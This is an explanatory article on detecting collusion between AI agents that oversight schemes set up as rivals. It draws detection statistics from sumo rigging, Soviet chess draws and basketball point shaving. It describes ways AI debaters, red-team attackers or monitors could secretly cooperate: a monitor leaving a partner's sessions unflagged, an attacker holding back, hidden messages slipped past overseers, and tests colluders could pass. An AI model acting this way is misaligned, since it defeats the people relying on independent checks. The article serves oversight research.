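# Detecting hidden collusion between AI agents meant to compete

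## Why overseers rely on rival AIs, and what collusion would mean

AI agents collude when they coordinate against the purpose of the people who set them up as rivals or as independent checks on one another. An agent here is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of steps toward a goal, such as writing code or arguing a case. Companies and researchers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, partly because models produce more work than people can read and partly because some of that work is too hard for the people who must approve it to evaluate. Several oversight methods set one AI system against another so that the human overseer can learn from the contest. These methods fail if the supposed rivals secretly help each other.

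Sport and public procurement also rely on competition between rivals who may secretly collude. Investigators in those fields have sometimes detected collusion from the results alone, as economists did with sumo wrestlers who threw bouts. To try the same with AI agents, we first need to know what their rivalry is meant to achieve.

### Three contests and what each one buys

In debate, two AIs argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge didn't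 have to know anything about passports beforehand, because the scoring is zero-sum. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

There is some evidence that debate between rivals helps a judge reach the right answer. Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest one in 88.9% of games. The gains are smaller when people are the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while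 a single expert arguing for one answer brought no such improvement. That comparison also gives a fair idea of what a judge would lose if the debaters colluded, because two colluding debaters are in effect a single adviser.

Red-team training is named after military exercises in which a red team attacks, a blue team defends, and the defender learns from its losses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this at scale for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read while it works. In each round, the training program picks a task and one spot, such as a single search result, where the attacker may write. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits the best. The program discards attacks that break the rules, inserts the rest, and lets the defender continue. The attacker earns a reward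 if the injection works, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train its model GPT-5.6, and in a later exercise fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on that model succeeded.

An attack success rate is only as reliable as the attacker's effort. Wallace and colleagues saw this rate fall during training each time a defender learned to block a trick, then recover as the attacker found another. The rate would also fall if the attacker stopped trying, and the company would then release a model whose weaknesses nobody had tested.

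The same dependence appears in a theorem from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who had one model play both attacker and defender. A separate scoring model gives each exchange a value *r* between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise *r*, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal scores 0. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, *r* is at least 0 for every possible prompt, so the scoring model would judge every answer safe. The attacker would use any prompt on which the defender scored below 0, and the defender could then do better by refusing, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium. If the attacker holds back to spare the defender, such a prompt can exist and stay hidden. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium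 is hard to reach in practice even when both sides try.

An AI monitor reviews another AI's work. OpenAI uses one on its internal coding agents, as Tarre (2026) reported in the trade press article *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews sessions after they end, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning. It looks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and it passes suspicious cases to people. The monitor and the agent aren't really competing, since nobody scores one against the other. The operator wants an independent check on far more sessions than staff could read. A rigged debate at least gives the judge a transcript to examine, but a monitor could cover for the agent by not flagging a session, and people who review only flagged sessions would never see it.

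### What counts as collusion

Published definitions of collusion differ in what they require. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines it as any unwanted cooperation between them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, uses almost the same wording. Neither specifies who must not want the cooperation. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the system designer's intended rules and benefits the agents at others' expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews a definition that requires neither secrecy nor intent, on the grounds that the harm is the same without them and that a definition should not depend on assuming software has intentions.

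The looser definition of collusion is the practical one for statistical work, because a table of wins and losses may show signs of coordination but not of secrecy or intent. Whether any coordination it shows was a fault depends on the designer's purpose.

Operators often want agents to coordinate, as when ten coding agents divide up a large program. Even in debate, the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed let both agents give the same answer, and two honest agents should do so when the question is easy. Repeated agreement between debaters is therefore weak evidence of collusion. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list distinguishing collusion from legitimate cooperation, which they call the boundary problem, among the open difficulties in applying human anti-cartel methods to AI.

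Correlated error differs from collusion because two models can make the same mistake simply by being alike, without coordinating. A monitor may overlook a security hole because it learned from the same faulty code samples as the agent that wrote the hole. This leaves the overseer just as badly off as collusion would, but it calls for a different remedy. It also leads to a different prediction about what happens when an unrelated agent makes the same mistake. A monitor with a blind spot will miss it again, while a monitor that was shielding a partner has no reason to.

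In tacit coordination, agents' behaviour fits together without any messages between them. Much of it is harmless. For example, two debaters might both start giving short opening statements because judges like them. It becomes collusion when it defeats the purpose of the arrangement, as when both learn not to challenge certain weak arguments. Economists and lawyers usually separate explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that this distinction may not hold for AI. Agents can communicate in ways very unlike ours, and their decisions can align through a common cause, such as a process that shaped them both.

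What an overseer can hope to find depends on which of three forms the collusion takes:

- **Agreed openly in words.** One debater writes to the other that they should both back the first answer. Anyone who reads the log can catch it.
- **Carried by a private channel.** This is a convention that lets one agent's messages carry information only its partner can use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, against 18% for GPT-3.5, while the older GPT-2 could not do it. Success rose when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Those models are now several generations old.
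- **Arising from shared incentives alone.** There is nothing to read, because each agent simply finds that going easy on the other pays. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which simple learning programs, competing in a model market, came to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging a word.

The last form has probably also occurred outside the laboratory. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two competitors. Reading messages would have turned up nothing, because the evidence was in the prices.

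### Would rival AIs collude?

In theory, two agents in a zero-sum game cannot both gain by cooperating. Irving and colleagues considered whether agents that remember earlier debates could trade favours across games. They concluded that memory makes no difference, because a player does at least as well by treating each game as separate. They also warned against relaxing the zero-sum rule. If the judge rewarded both agents whenever both seemed honest, the two could agree on statements that sound consistent but are all lies, because nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against.

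This argument applies only to agents that care about nothing but the score, and training on a score doesn't guarantee that. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the research agenda for the Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the possibility that a model aware of its own training may want to avoid modification. Two debaters with that aim would share an interest that isn't part of any scoring rule. In practice, the two sides' scores also need not cancel out as they do in the theory. Wallace and colleagues describe their rewards as typically asymmetric, with the defender rewarded for finishing its task as well as for resisting.

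Agents that share an interest may still fail to act on it together. The best-known argument for this comes from K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people, and Drexler restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. According to Drexler, collusion is easy when the actors are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves. It becomes fragile when the actors are many and different, their communication is restricted, each decision stands alone, and above all when a single defector can spoil the scheme. Drexler adds that good engineering tends to create these fragile conditions anyway, because someone who wants reliable answers will have several competing systems propose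 them and a varied set of critics attack them, and any one critic might expose the collusion.

The opposing argument is that two instances of one model don't need to bargain, because each can work out what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sets out this reasoning for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that faces a near-copy may reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice, so it cooperates, even in a single round with no communication. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, but an overseer has to worry about whether models use it, even if it is unsound.

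The two camps are closer than they look, since similarity is on Drexler's own list of conditions that make collusion easy. In practice they differ over which systems they have in mind, and the systems people have actually built fit the conditions that make collusion easy better than those that make it hard. Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles. OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then trained it against a set of defenders that included GPT-5.5, though the use of many defenders does count in Drexler's favour. Irving and colleagues recommend the same weights for both debaters, with good reason, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she can tell lies that he can't refute, and using copies is an easy way to match them evenly. They even suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover but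 would help only if the opponent wanted to expose it.

So Drexler's argument is more reassuring about arrangements that could be built than about current ones. The 2025 survey found very few investigations of whether safety methods built on rivalry withstand collusion. AISI lists two of the central questions as open problems: how to prevent collusion between AI agents and the system that monitors them, and what exactly "independent" must mean when a safety proposal calls for independent models. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for general results on which conditions make collusion easier, including how similar the agents are, and says it is unlikely to fund work that only shows a correlation in one setting.

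### Reading results: a coin-flip example

If nobody can predict whether a given pair of agents will collude, overseers have to watch how the pair behaves. They can compare that behaviour with an honest baseline, which is the range of results to expect if every agent competes as intended. A test for a biased coin uses the same kind of baseline. A fair coin flipped 100 times should give about 50 heads, with some variation due to chance.

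A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 flips, so the tester needs to choose a rule before the flipping starts. Suppose the rule is to flag any coin that shows 59 heads or more. A fair coin will do that by luck about 4.4% of the time. This is the false-positive rate, the share of honest cases that the test wrongly flags. If the coin is bent and lands heads 60% of the time, the rule will flag it in about 62% of trials. This is the test's power, the chance of flagging a fault of a given size when it is present. Power drops to about 24% for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

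Raising the threshold to, say, 65 heads would clear nearly all fair coins but also miss most bent ones. With a fixed number of flips, fewer false alarms always means less power to detect bent coins, and only more flips can improve both.

Investigators usually run the test over many contests to find cases that deserve a closer look, which is called a screen. If 10 of 1,000 pairs of agents collude strongly enough to act like the 60% coin, the rule flags about 6 of them, along with about 44 innocent pairs. A flag is a reason to investigate, but most of the investigations will find nothing.

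All of these figures assume that 50% was the right baseline. That is correct for a coin and, by symmetry, for two copies of one model that swap sides at random, but it can be badly wrong elsewhere. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest player won nearly nine games in ten. A tester who expected an even split would have flagged the contest at once, although neither side had thrown a game. The honest player also won 90.4% of six-pixel games when the liar moved first, compared with 87.4% when the honest player did, so a tester who ignored turn order could have mistaken the three-point difference for collusion.

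## Evidence from sumo and chess results

Professional sumo is a rare case in which economists inferred collusion from results alone and physical evidence of it turned up later. Every bout has a winner and a loser, the records are public, and the promotion rules make it fairly easy to work out who would want to buy a win, and from whom. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) used almost every official bout in the top ranks from January 1989 to January 2000, about 32,000 bouts among 281 wrestlers. They looked for signatures, meaning patterns in results that would be expected under collusion but not under honest rivalry.

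### What an eighth win is worth

Nearly 70 wrestlers enter each top-rank tournament and fight one bout a day for 15 days. A wrestler who wins eight or more bouts is sure to rise in the rankings, and one who wins seven or fewer falls, so the eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for an ordinary win. Duggan and Levitt valued each place at about $3,000 a year on average. Dropping a place could cost much more near the bottom of the top ranks, since the fortieth-ranked wrestler earned about $170,000 a year and the seventieth about $15,000.

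Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day. The difference between winning and losing is 11 ranking places for the first wrestler and three for the second. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* (2012), worked out when such a pair can strike a deal. Let *p* be the chance that the wrestler who needs the win would lose an honest bout, and let *G* be what winning rather than losing is worth to him. A guaranteed win is worth *pG* more to him on average than an honest bout, since he would have won the rest of the time anyway. If the opponent agrees about the odds and values a win at *g*, he gives up *pg* on average by throwing the bout. Any payment between *pg* and *pG* leaves both better off, so a deal is possible whenever *G* is larger than *g*.

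If both wrestlers are equally likely to win a real fight, and each place in the rankings is worth what Duggan and Levitt estimate, the buyer would pay up to about $16,500 and the seller would accept anything over about $4,500. Hori and Iwamoto's full model also includes the penalty for getting caught and the cost of raising the money, which make a deal less likely, and the risk of injury in a real fight, which makes a deal more likely.

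Two wrestlers can both gain by cooperating, even though one's win is always the other's loss, because the same win can be worth much more in the rankings to one wrestler than to the other. The argument by Irving and colleagues that zero-sum rivals cannot profit from trading favours therefore doesn't apply to such contests.

### Too many eighth wins

If every wrestler had an even chance in every bout, 19.6% would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In the real tournaments, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. Those two shares total 38.2%, close to the expected 39.2%, so the extra eights seem to have come mostly from wrestlers who would otherwise have had seven. Nine wins were also more common than six (16.2% against 13.9%), although even odds would make them equally common. Duggan and Levitt attribute this to some wrestlers buying a win on day 13 or 14 and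 then turning out not to need it.

Final totals don't show who beat whom. Duggan and Levitt therefore ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In slightly simplified form, their equation for one wrestler in one bout is:

Win = *β* · Margin + *γ* · Rank gap + *λ* + *ε*

Win equals 1 if the wrestler wins and 0 if he loses. A wrestler is on the margin if he could still either reach eight wins or fall short, which on the last day means that he has exactly seven. Margin equals 1 if only this wrestler is on the margin, −1 if only his opponent is, and 0 if both or neither are. Rank gap is the difference in their official ranks, *λ* is how this wrestler usually does against this opponent, and *ε* is chance. The main quantity is *β*, the excess win rate, which measures how far a wrestler's win rate exceeds the honest baseline when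 he alone needs the win.

The baseline is the same two wrestlers' other bouts. Opponents in a typical bout met about ten times over the period, so the regression could compare each pair with itself and control for differences in ability. The excess win rate was about 25 percentage points on the last day, 15 on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12. Duggan and Levitt found no clear excess on day 11. This is what one would expect if wrestlers wait to see whether they need to buy a win before doing so.

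An excess of 25 percentage points implies that wrestlers rigged about half of these last-day bouts. Suppose they rig a share *s*. The wrestler who needs the win then wins all the rigged bouts and half of the honest ones, so his win rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, or 1/2 + *s*/2. The excess over an even chance is *s*/2, so if the excess is 25 points, *s* is 50%. This calculation assumes that rigging explains the whole excess, which a defender of the wrestlers would dispute.

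### Rigging or extra effort

A wrestler with more to gain may win more often because he fights harder, not because the bout is rigged. Duggan and Levitt addressed this objection by looking for other patterns that rigging would produce but extra effort would not. Honest incentives can produce lopsided results in other sports too, and a similar objection is central to a dispute over point shaving in college basketball.

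The most telling sign of collusion is payback, the return of an earlier favour. Of the pairs who met when one wrestler was on the margin, 74% met again within a year. At that next meeting, the win rate of the wrestler who had been on the margin was about 7 percentage points lower than expected. By the meeting after that, it was back to normal.

Duggan and Levitt then separated wrestlers who had won on the margin from those who had lost, since a wrestler would not owe a favour to an opponent who beat him. The winners did about 10 points worse at their next meeting with the same opponent than in the bouts just before, while the losers showed no such dip. Effort does not easily explain this pattern, because a wrestler worn out by an all-out fight would do badly against everyone, whether or not he had won.

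Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, repeated the payback test with data from a public archive. For the original period, they found a drop of 9.4 points after a win on the margin and essentially none after a loss. Over the longer period from 1983 to 2019, the drop after a win was 6.8 points, and the change after a loss was still too small to distinguish from chance. The longer period includes the original one, so the second result is only partly a new test.

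Wrestlers who deliberately lost probably received more in return than a win at a later meeting. Duggan and Levitt calculated that wrestlers gave back about two-thirds of their excess wins at the next meeting, which is too little to make up for wins worth four times as much as ordinary ones. There were rumours of cash payments in sumo, but match results cannot show them.

There were also signs of deals between stables, the training houses where wrestlers live under a master who benefits from their rank. For each bout on the margin, Duggan and Levitt calculated how often the wrestler in need had won in all other such bouts between the same two stables, regardless of which stable he came from. When that rate was 10 percentage points higher, the wrestler in need was about 3 percentage points more likely to win the bout in question. Greater effort or knowledge of the other stable's weaknesses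 would not explain this pattern. If stable A had such an advantage over stable B, A's wrestlers would win more often when they were in need, but they would also beat B's wrestlers more often when B's were in need, so the two stables' success rates in these bouts would not rise together.

Publicity also affected the results. In the spring of 1996, a stable-master and another former wrestler publicly alleged rigging, then died within hours of each other in the same hospital. Police found no evidence of foul play, but the press took an interest. Coverage picked up again in late 1999, when a former wrestler named Itai came forward. In the three tournaments most exposed to this attention, the excess win rate over the last three days, normally 12 to 16 points, disappeared. If effort had caused the excess, it is hard to see why wrestlers would stop trying when reporters were watching. Three tournaments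 is not much data, though, and in one of the three versions of the regression the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

The excess also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for one of the tournament's prizes, worth between $20,000 and $100,000. Duggan and Levitt read this as a sign that such opponents would not agree to lose. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because an honest opponent would also fight harder for a prize.

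The last test used the names of 29 wrestlers whom two former wrestlers had publicly identified as corrupt and 14 who they said refused to rig bouts. When two wrestlers from the corrupt list met and one needed the win, his excess win rate was 26 percentage points. Between two wrestlers on neither list, it was 18 points. Duggan and Levitt found no excess that they could distinguish from zero in bouts involving anyone on the clean list, whether he needed the win or was the opponent who might have sold it. Clean wrestlers had just as much reason to try hard for an eighth win, but extra effort apparently did little to raise their win rate. The high figure for unlisted wrestlers also suggests that the two former wrestlers had named only a fraction of those involved.

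Duggan and Levitt considered another innocent explanation, that wrestlers lose deliberately out of kindness to an opponent who needs the win more. They thought this unlikely because a loss costs a wrestler about $10,000. Kindness also wouldn't explain why the opponent returns the favour the next time the two meet.

### Predictions that failed

The data did not support two of the predictions. Under the theory of repeated games, collusion is easier to sustain between partners who expect to meet often, since each can punish the other for cheating on the deal. It should therefore weaken in the last year of a wrestler's career, when little time remains for punishment. In the published tables, wrestlers who had met more often in the preceding year were, if anything, slightly less successful on the margin, but the effect was far too small to distinguish from zero. Wrestlers in their last year did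 2 to 4 points worse on the margin, a difference that could also be due to chance.

This is easy to miss because the abstract of Duggan and Levitt's 2000 working paper lists both patterns as findings, and the introduction of the published article still includes the drop in the last year. A related prediction had somewhat more support: a veteran of five years was about 4 percentage points more likely than a newcomer to win on the margin. That fits the idea that a wrestler needs time to build a reputation for keeping his side of a deal, but experience might also help an honest wrestler under pressure.

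These failures mostly concern how wrestlers enforced their deals. The evidence that they made deals comes from payback, the stables and the insiders' lists, none of which depends on how often a pair met. The failures are still a useful warning that some of the many signatures theory suggests will not appear even where collusion is common. An investigator who reports only the signatures that do appear makes a screen look more reliable than it is.

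### Sumo after 2000

Rigging should decline if the reward for it shrinks. With this in mind, Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010) updated the study in *Corruption in Professional Sumo* and found that rigging fell after January 2000 and reappeared between 2003 and 2006. They also found that the eighth win lost its special value from 2000 to 2003 and then regained it. If that is right, rigging fell and rose with the incentive. Hori and Iwamoto agree that rigging declined but doubt this explanation, because they don't think the importance of a winning record changed that much. The publicity around Itai's accusations, which came at about the same time, could also explain the decline.

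Hori and Iwamoto's data cover about 390,000 bouts from November 1988 to July 2012, including the lower divisions, where trainees fight. They first repeated Duggan and Levitt's analysis and found the same 25-point excess on the last day. For wrestlers below the sport's biggest stars, the excess was 27 points up to January 2000 and 11 points from March 2000 to January 2011. Payback also declined between the two periods. In the earlier period, a wrestler who had won on the margin did 14.5 points worse if he met the same opponent in the next tournament. In the later period, the drop was 3 points, the same as for wrestlers who had lost, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

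The lower divisions served as a comparison group. Trainees fight seven bouts per tournament, and their fourth win brings a jump in rank much as the eighth does higher up. Yet their totals follow the pattern of even odds almost perfectly. Hori and Iwamoto give several reasons why rigging would rarely pay there:

- Most bouts pair trainees with identical records, so both usually need the win and neither has a reason to sell.
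- Trainees have little money.
- They are unlikely to meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they can't promise to return the favour.

Some trainees who need a win face an opponent with less at stake, and their bouts test the effort explanation directly. If needing a win made wrestlers fight much harder, these trainees should have won more often than usual. From 1989 to 2000, their excess win rate in the last bout was −0.3 percentage points, give or take about 8. That is consistent with a small effect of effort, but not with one close to 25 points. The comparison is imperfect because a trainee's promotion is worth less money, but it is some of the best evidence that effort alone could not have produced the results in the top ranks.

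Physical evidence of rigging emerged in February 2011, in text messages that Japanese police had seized while investigating illegal betting on baseball by people in sumo. In the messages, wrestlers agreed on the results of bouts in advance. The Japan Sumo Association, which had always denied that rigging took place, cancelled its spring tournament and named 23 people as involved. It told 19 wrestlers to retire and one stable-master to leave his job, and it suspended the other three for two years.

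The scandal made it possible to check the statistics against the messages. Hori and Iwamoto examined bouts from March 2000 to January 2011 that took place on the last three days of a tournament and in which one wrestler needed the win. That wrestler's excess win rate was 4.5 percentage points when neither man was later punished, about 12 when one was, and about 20 when both were. So the wrestlers caught through their phone messages had, on average, more suspicious results than the others. The smaller excess among the unpunished wrestlers suggests that the association did not find everyone who fixed bouts.

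After the scandal, Hori and Iwamoto could no longer detect rigging, but they had only about 3,000 bouts to work with. Their estimate for the last day was an excess of 6.8 points, give or take about 15, which is compatible with both no rigging and the 11 points they had measured before the scandal. They also point out that their method can't tell a clean sport from one in which wrestlers have learned to hide rigging better.

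### How wrestlers could pass the test

Kashaev and colleagues show that, in theory, wrestlers could collude without producing the excess win rate that Duggan and Levitt looked for. They start by describing what honest rivals can do. Imagine two wrestlers in separate rooms, each of whom knows whether he needs the win but not whether his opponent does. They may share habits, moods or even a plan made beforehand, but each must choose whether to fight hard without reacting to the other's situation. One man's chance of fighting hard therefore cannot depend on what the other has at stake. Duggan and Levitt's regression checks a version of this condition using wins and losses, so it has to assume that results reflect skill and that skill doesn't change when a wrestler needs a win, which the effort objection disputes.

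If the sport changed its rules so that a draw counted as a win for both wrestlers and a bout that both forfeited didn't count at all, two colluders could make the same choice whenever at least one of them needed a win, and opposite choices when neither did. Each would still fight hard exactly half the time, whatever the other had at stake, so neither wrestler's rate would change and the test would not detect the collusion.

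A test on pairs of choices would catch the colluders. It scores each bout +1 if the two choices match and −1 if they differ, then averages the scores for each of the four combinations of stakes. The total is the sum of the three averages in which someone needs a win, minus the one in which nobody does. For wrestlers in separate rooms, it must lie between −2 and 2. Suppose 1 means fighting hard and −1 means easing off. One man plans to choose *a*₀ when he doesn't need the win and *a*₁ when he does, and the other's planned choices are *b*₀ and *b*₁. The total for any fixed plan is then *a*₀(*b*₁ − *b*₀) + *a*₁(*b*₁ + *b*₀). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2, and an average over many plans can't go beyond those limits. The colluders' total is 4. Physicists use the same limit, known as the CHSH inequality, to test whether distant particles behave independently.

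The scheme requires draws, which real sumo does not have. Kashaev and colleagues take this as a reason for sports not to introduce draws, and they point to chess, where draws are common.

### Draws in Soviet chess

For much of the Cold War, a series of tournaments ending with the Candidates tournament decided who would challenge the world chess champion. In the Candidates, every player played every other, with one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Soviet players won all five Candidates tournaments from Budapest in 1950 to Curaçao in 1962. After Curaçao, the American player Bobby Fischer accused the Soviets of arranging their games against one another, as *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?* recounts.

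Two chess players who agree to a draw share one point, the same total as if one of them had won, so as a pair they gain no points. But they gain rest, because a short draw takes almost no effort, and neither risks a loss. According to WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel*, this matters in a long and exhausting event. A Soviet player could save energy for his games against foreigners, while the foreigners had to work through a full schedule. Both colluding players can benefit without taking points from each other because their collusion puts the other contestants at a disadvantage.

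The pattern appeared at a 1952 qualifying tournament in Saltsjöbaden, Sweden, where five Soviet players met one another in ten games and drew all ten. Nine of those games lasted no more than 22 moves, and the five players took the top five places. Even if honest games between them had ended in a draw 70% of the time, all ten would be draws in only about 3% of such tournaments. The short games add to the suspicion. But two cautious players may each want a quick draw and agree to one without any prior plan, so a single tournament can't establish that the players colluded.

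Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, tested the suspicion that Soviet chess players agreed to draw with each other, using games from 1940 to 1978. Earlier economic models of tournaments allowed only for wins and losses, so they extended the model to include draws. They adjusted for the players' strength using ratings and compared international qualifying events with the Soviet Union's own championships. The national championships serve as a baseline because Soviet players there had no foreigners to save their strength for. If Soviet players were helping each other against outsiders, rather than drawing often by temperament, the extra draws should appear only in the international events. Moul and Nye concluded that the results fit an agreement to draw and did not fit honest competition among the Soviet players.

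They then simulated the five Candidates tournaments many times, with and without the drawing agreement. A Soviet player won all five in 60% of simulations with collusion and 25% without it. The actual Soviet sweep is therefore weak evidence of an agreement. It is only 2.4 times as likely under collusion as under honest play, so someone who began with even odds on collusion should move to about 71%. One winner per tournament provides little information, so the case for collusion has to come from the draws in hundreds of individual games.

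The 25% figure also depends on the study's estimates of the foreign players' strength, which have drawn criticism. *Calculating Collusion* (2010), a post on a blog about the history of the world championship, examined the study's 2006 draft, which had put the chance of a sweep with collusion at 75%. The draft estimated that the American Samuel Reshevsky had a 27% chance of winning the 1953 Candidates tournament if everyone played honestly and an 8% chance if the Soviets colluded. These estimates used ratings that the statistician Jeff Sonas calculated decades after the games. The ratings placed Reshevsky above Vasily Smyslov, although Smyslov had won four of their post-war games, drawn nine and lost none. They also placed the Swedish player Gideon Ståhlberg level with three leading Soviet players, but he finished last in the tournament.

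The blog's explanation is that Soviet and Western players rarely met. Only games between two groups show how their strengths compare, so when such games are rare, ratings can be reasonable within each group but wrong about the gap between them. If Western players were overrated relative to Soviet players, the chance of a Soviet sweep without collusion was above 25%, and the harm to Reshevsky was smaller than the draft suggested. The objection weakens the evidence from draws less, because that evidence compares Soviet players abroad with Soviet players at home, which is a comparison within one group.

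A later paper, *A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess* (Hankin, 2020), used only the results of the 1962 tournament at Curaçao, without outside ratings. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and a player of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Hankin added an imaginary third contestant who wins whenever the game is drawn. If that contestant has strength *d*, the chance of a draw is *d*/(*a* + *b* + *d*), leaving aside an adjustment for the advantage of playing White. A pact to draw makes *d* larger in games between its members than in other games. Hankin found evidence of collusion at Curaçao, and signs in the scores that the arrangement had worked. Under honest play, the probability of results as extreme as those suggesting collusion was below 1 in 100,000.

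### The signatures

Duggan and Levitt, like Moul and Nye, started from incentives. Before looking at the data, they asked who would gain from a fixed result, who could supply it and how the supplier would be rewarded. This limits the number of patterns to test and makes a predicted pattern harder to dismiss as luck when it appears. The two sports yield six signatures of collusion. To test for each one, an investigator needs particular records and must rule out an innocent explanation.

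| Signature | Example | Records needed | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just past a threshold that brings a reward | Many more sumo wrestlers finish with eight wins than with seven | Final totals | Contestants try harder near the threshold |
| The side with more at stake wins too often | An excess of 25 points on the last day | Each result, with both sides' stakes | Extra effort by that side |
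| Payback | The winner does worse at the next meeting with the same opponent, and then recovers | Repeated meetings between named pairs | A slump in form, which would show against every opponent |
| Favours run both ways between two groups | Success on the margin between pairs of stables | Group membership | Some groups care less about beating an opponent in need |
| The pattern fades when colluding becomes riskier or less useful | Press attention in sumo; trainees who can't return a favour | A change in scrutiny or incentives, with results before and after | Something else changed at the same time |
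| Rivals go easy on one another but not on outsiders | Short draws between Soviet players abroad | Results inside and outside the group, and a measure of effort such as game length | Evenly matched or cautious players |

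## False alarms in college basketball and other sports

Duggan and Levitt had several ways to check whether extra effort explained the sumo results. The economist Justin Wolfers had fewer when he studied US college basketball. He found a pattern in the scores that bribery would produce, and it implied that players had fixed about 500 games. Other economists then found the same pattern in games that hardly anyone had a reason to fix, and one of them reproduced it by simulating teams that only try to win.

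### Winning by too little

Many basketball bets are on the margin of victory. A bookmaker who expects one team to win by about 12 points may set a point spread of 12.5. Bets on that team, the favourite, then pay out only if it wins by 13 or more, which gamblers call covering the spread. Bets on the underdog pay out if it wins or if it loses by 12 or less. In point shaving, a gambler bribes a player on the favourite to keep the margin below the spread, then bets on the underdog. The player can do this and still win the game. According to *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of the debate, Stevin Smith, the central figure in a 1994 scandal at Arizona State, told investigators that he mainly slacked off on defence because he feared poor shooting would look more suspicious.

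Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, looked for traces of such deals in 44,120 games from the 1989–90 to 2004–05 seasons. On average, the spread was an accurate forecast of the margin. Wolfers then assumed that the margins in honest games would fall symmetrically around it. If *M* is the favourite's winning margin and *S* is the spread, this means:

P(0 < *M* < *S*) = P(*S* < *M* < 2*S*)

A team favoured by 14, for example, should win by 1 to 13 points as often as it wins by 15 to 27. Point shaving would move games from the upper range to the lower one, mostly among strong favourites, who can give away points without losing. Among teams favoured by 12 or more, 46.2% of games fell in the lower range and 40.7% in the upper.

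Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *Is Point Shaving in College Basketball Widespread?*, explain how Wolfers turned this gap of 5.5 percentage points into a share of fixed games. Without shaving, each range would have held about 43.5% of games, so shaving must have moved roughly 3% of games from one range to the other. A bribe changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have covered the spread, which happens about half the time, so the share of strong favourites with a bribed player must be twice as large, or about 6%. The sumo calculation doubled the excess win rate for the same reason. Strong favourites play in roughly a fifth of games, so the estimate is a little over 1% of all games, which gives the figure of 500.

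All of this assumes that honest margins are symmetric. If they are lopsided, some or all of the 6% could be an error in the baseline. Wolfers called his evidence prima facie, and in a radio interview on WPSU (2006) he accepted that favourites might just become careless. He answered that they still won as many games as expected, whereas a careless team should also lose a few. That addresses carelessness, but not a team that deliberately gives up points to make its victory safer.

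### The same pattern where fixing is unlikely

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, compared games in which point shaving was more and less plausible. They first grouped games by how the spread changed beforehand. Bookmakers tend to raise the spread when money comes in on the favourite and lower it when money comes in on the underdog, the side a fixer would bet on. The spread had risen before 4,350 games and had fallen or stayed the same before 4,956, according to the University of Illinois' *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*. If bribery had caused the pattern, it should have been stronger in the second group, but they found very similar patterns in both.

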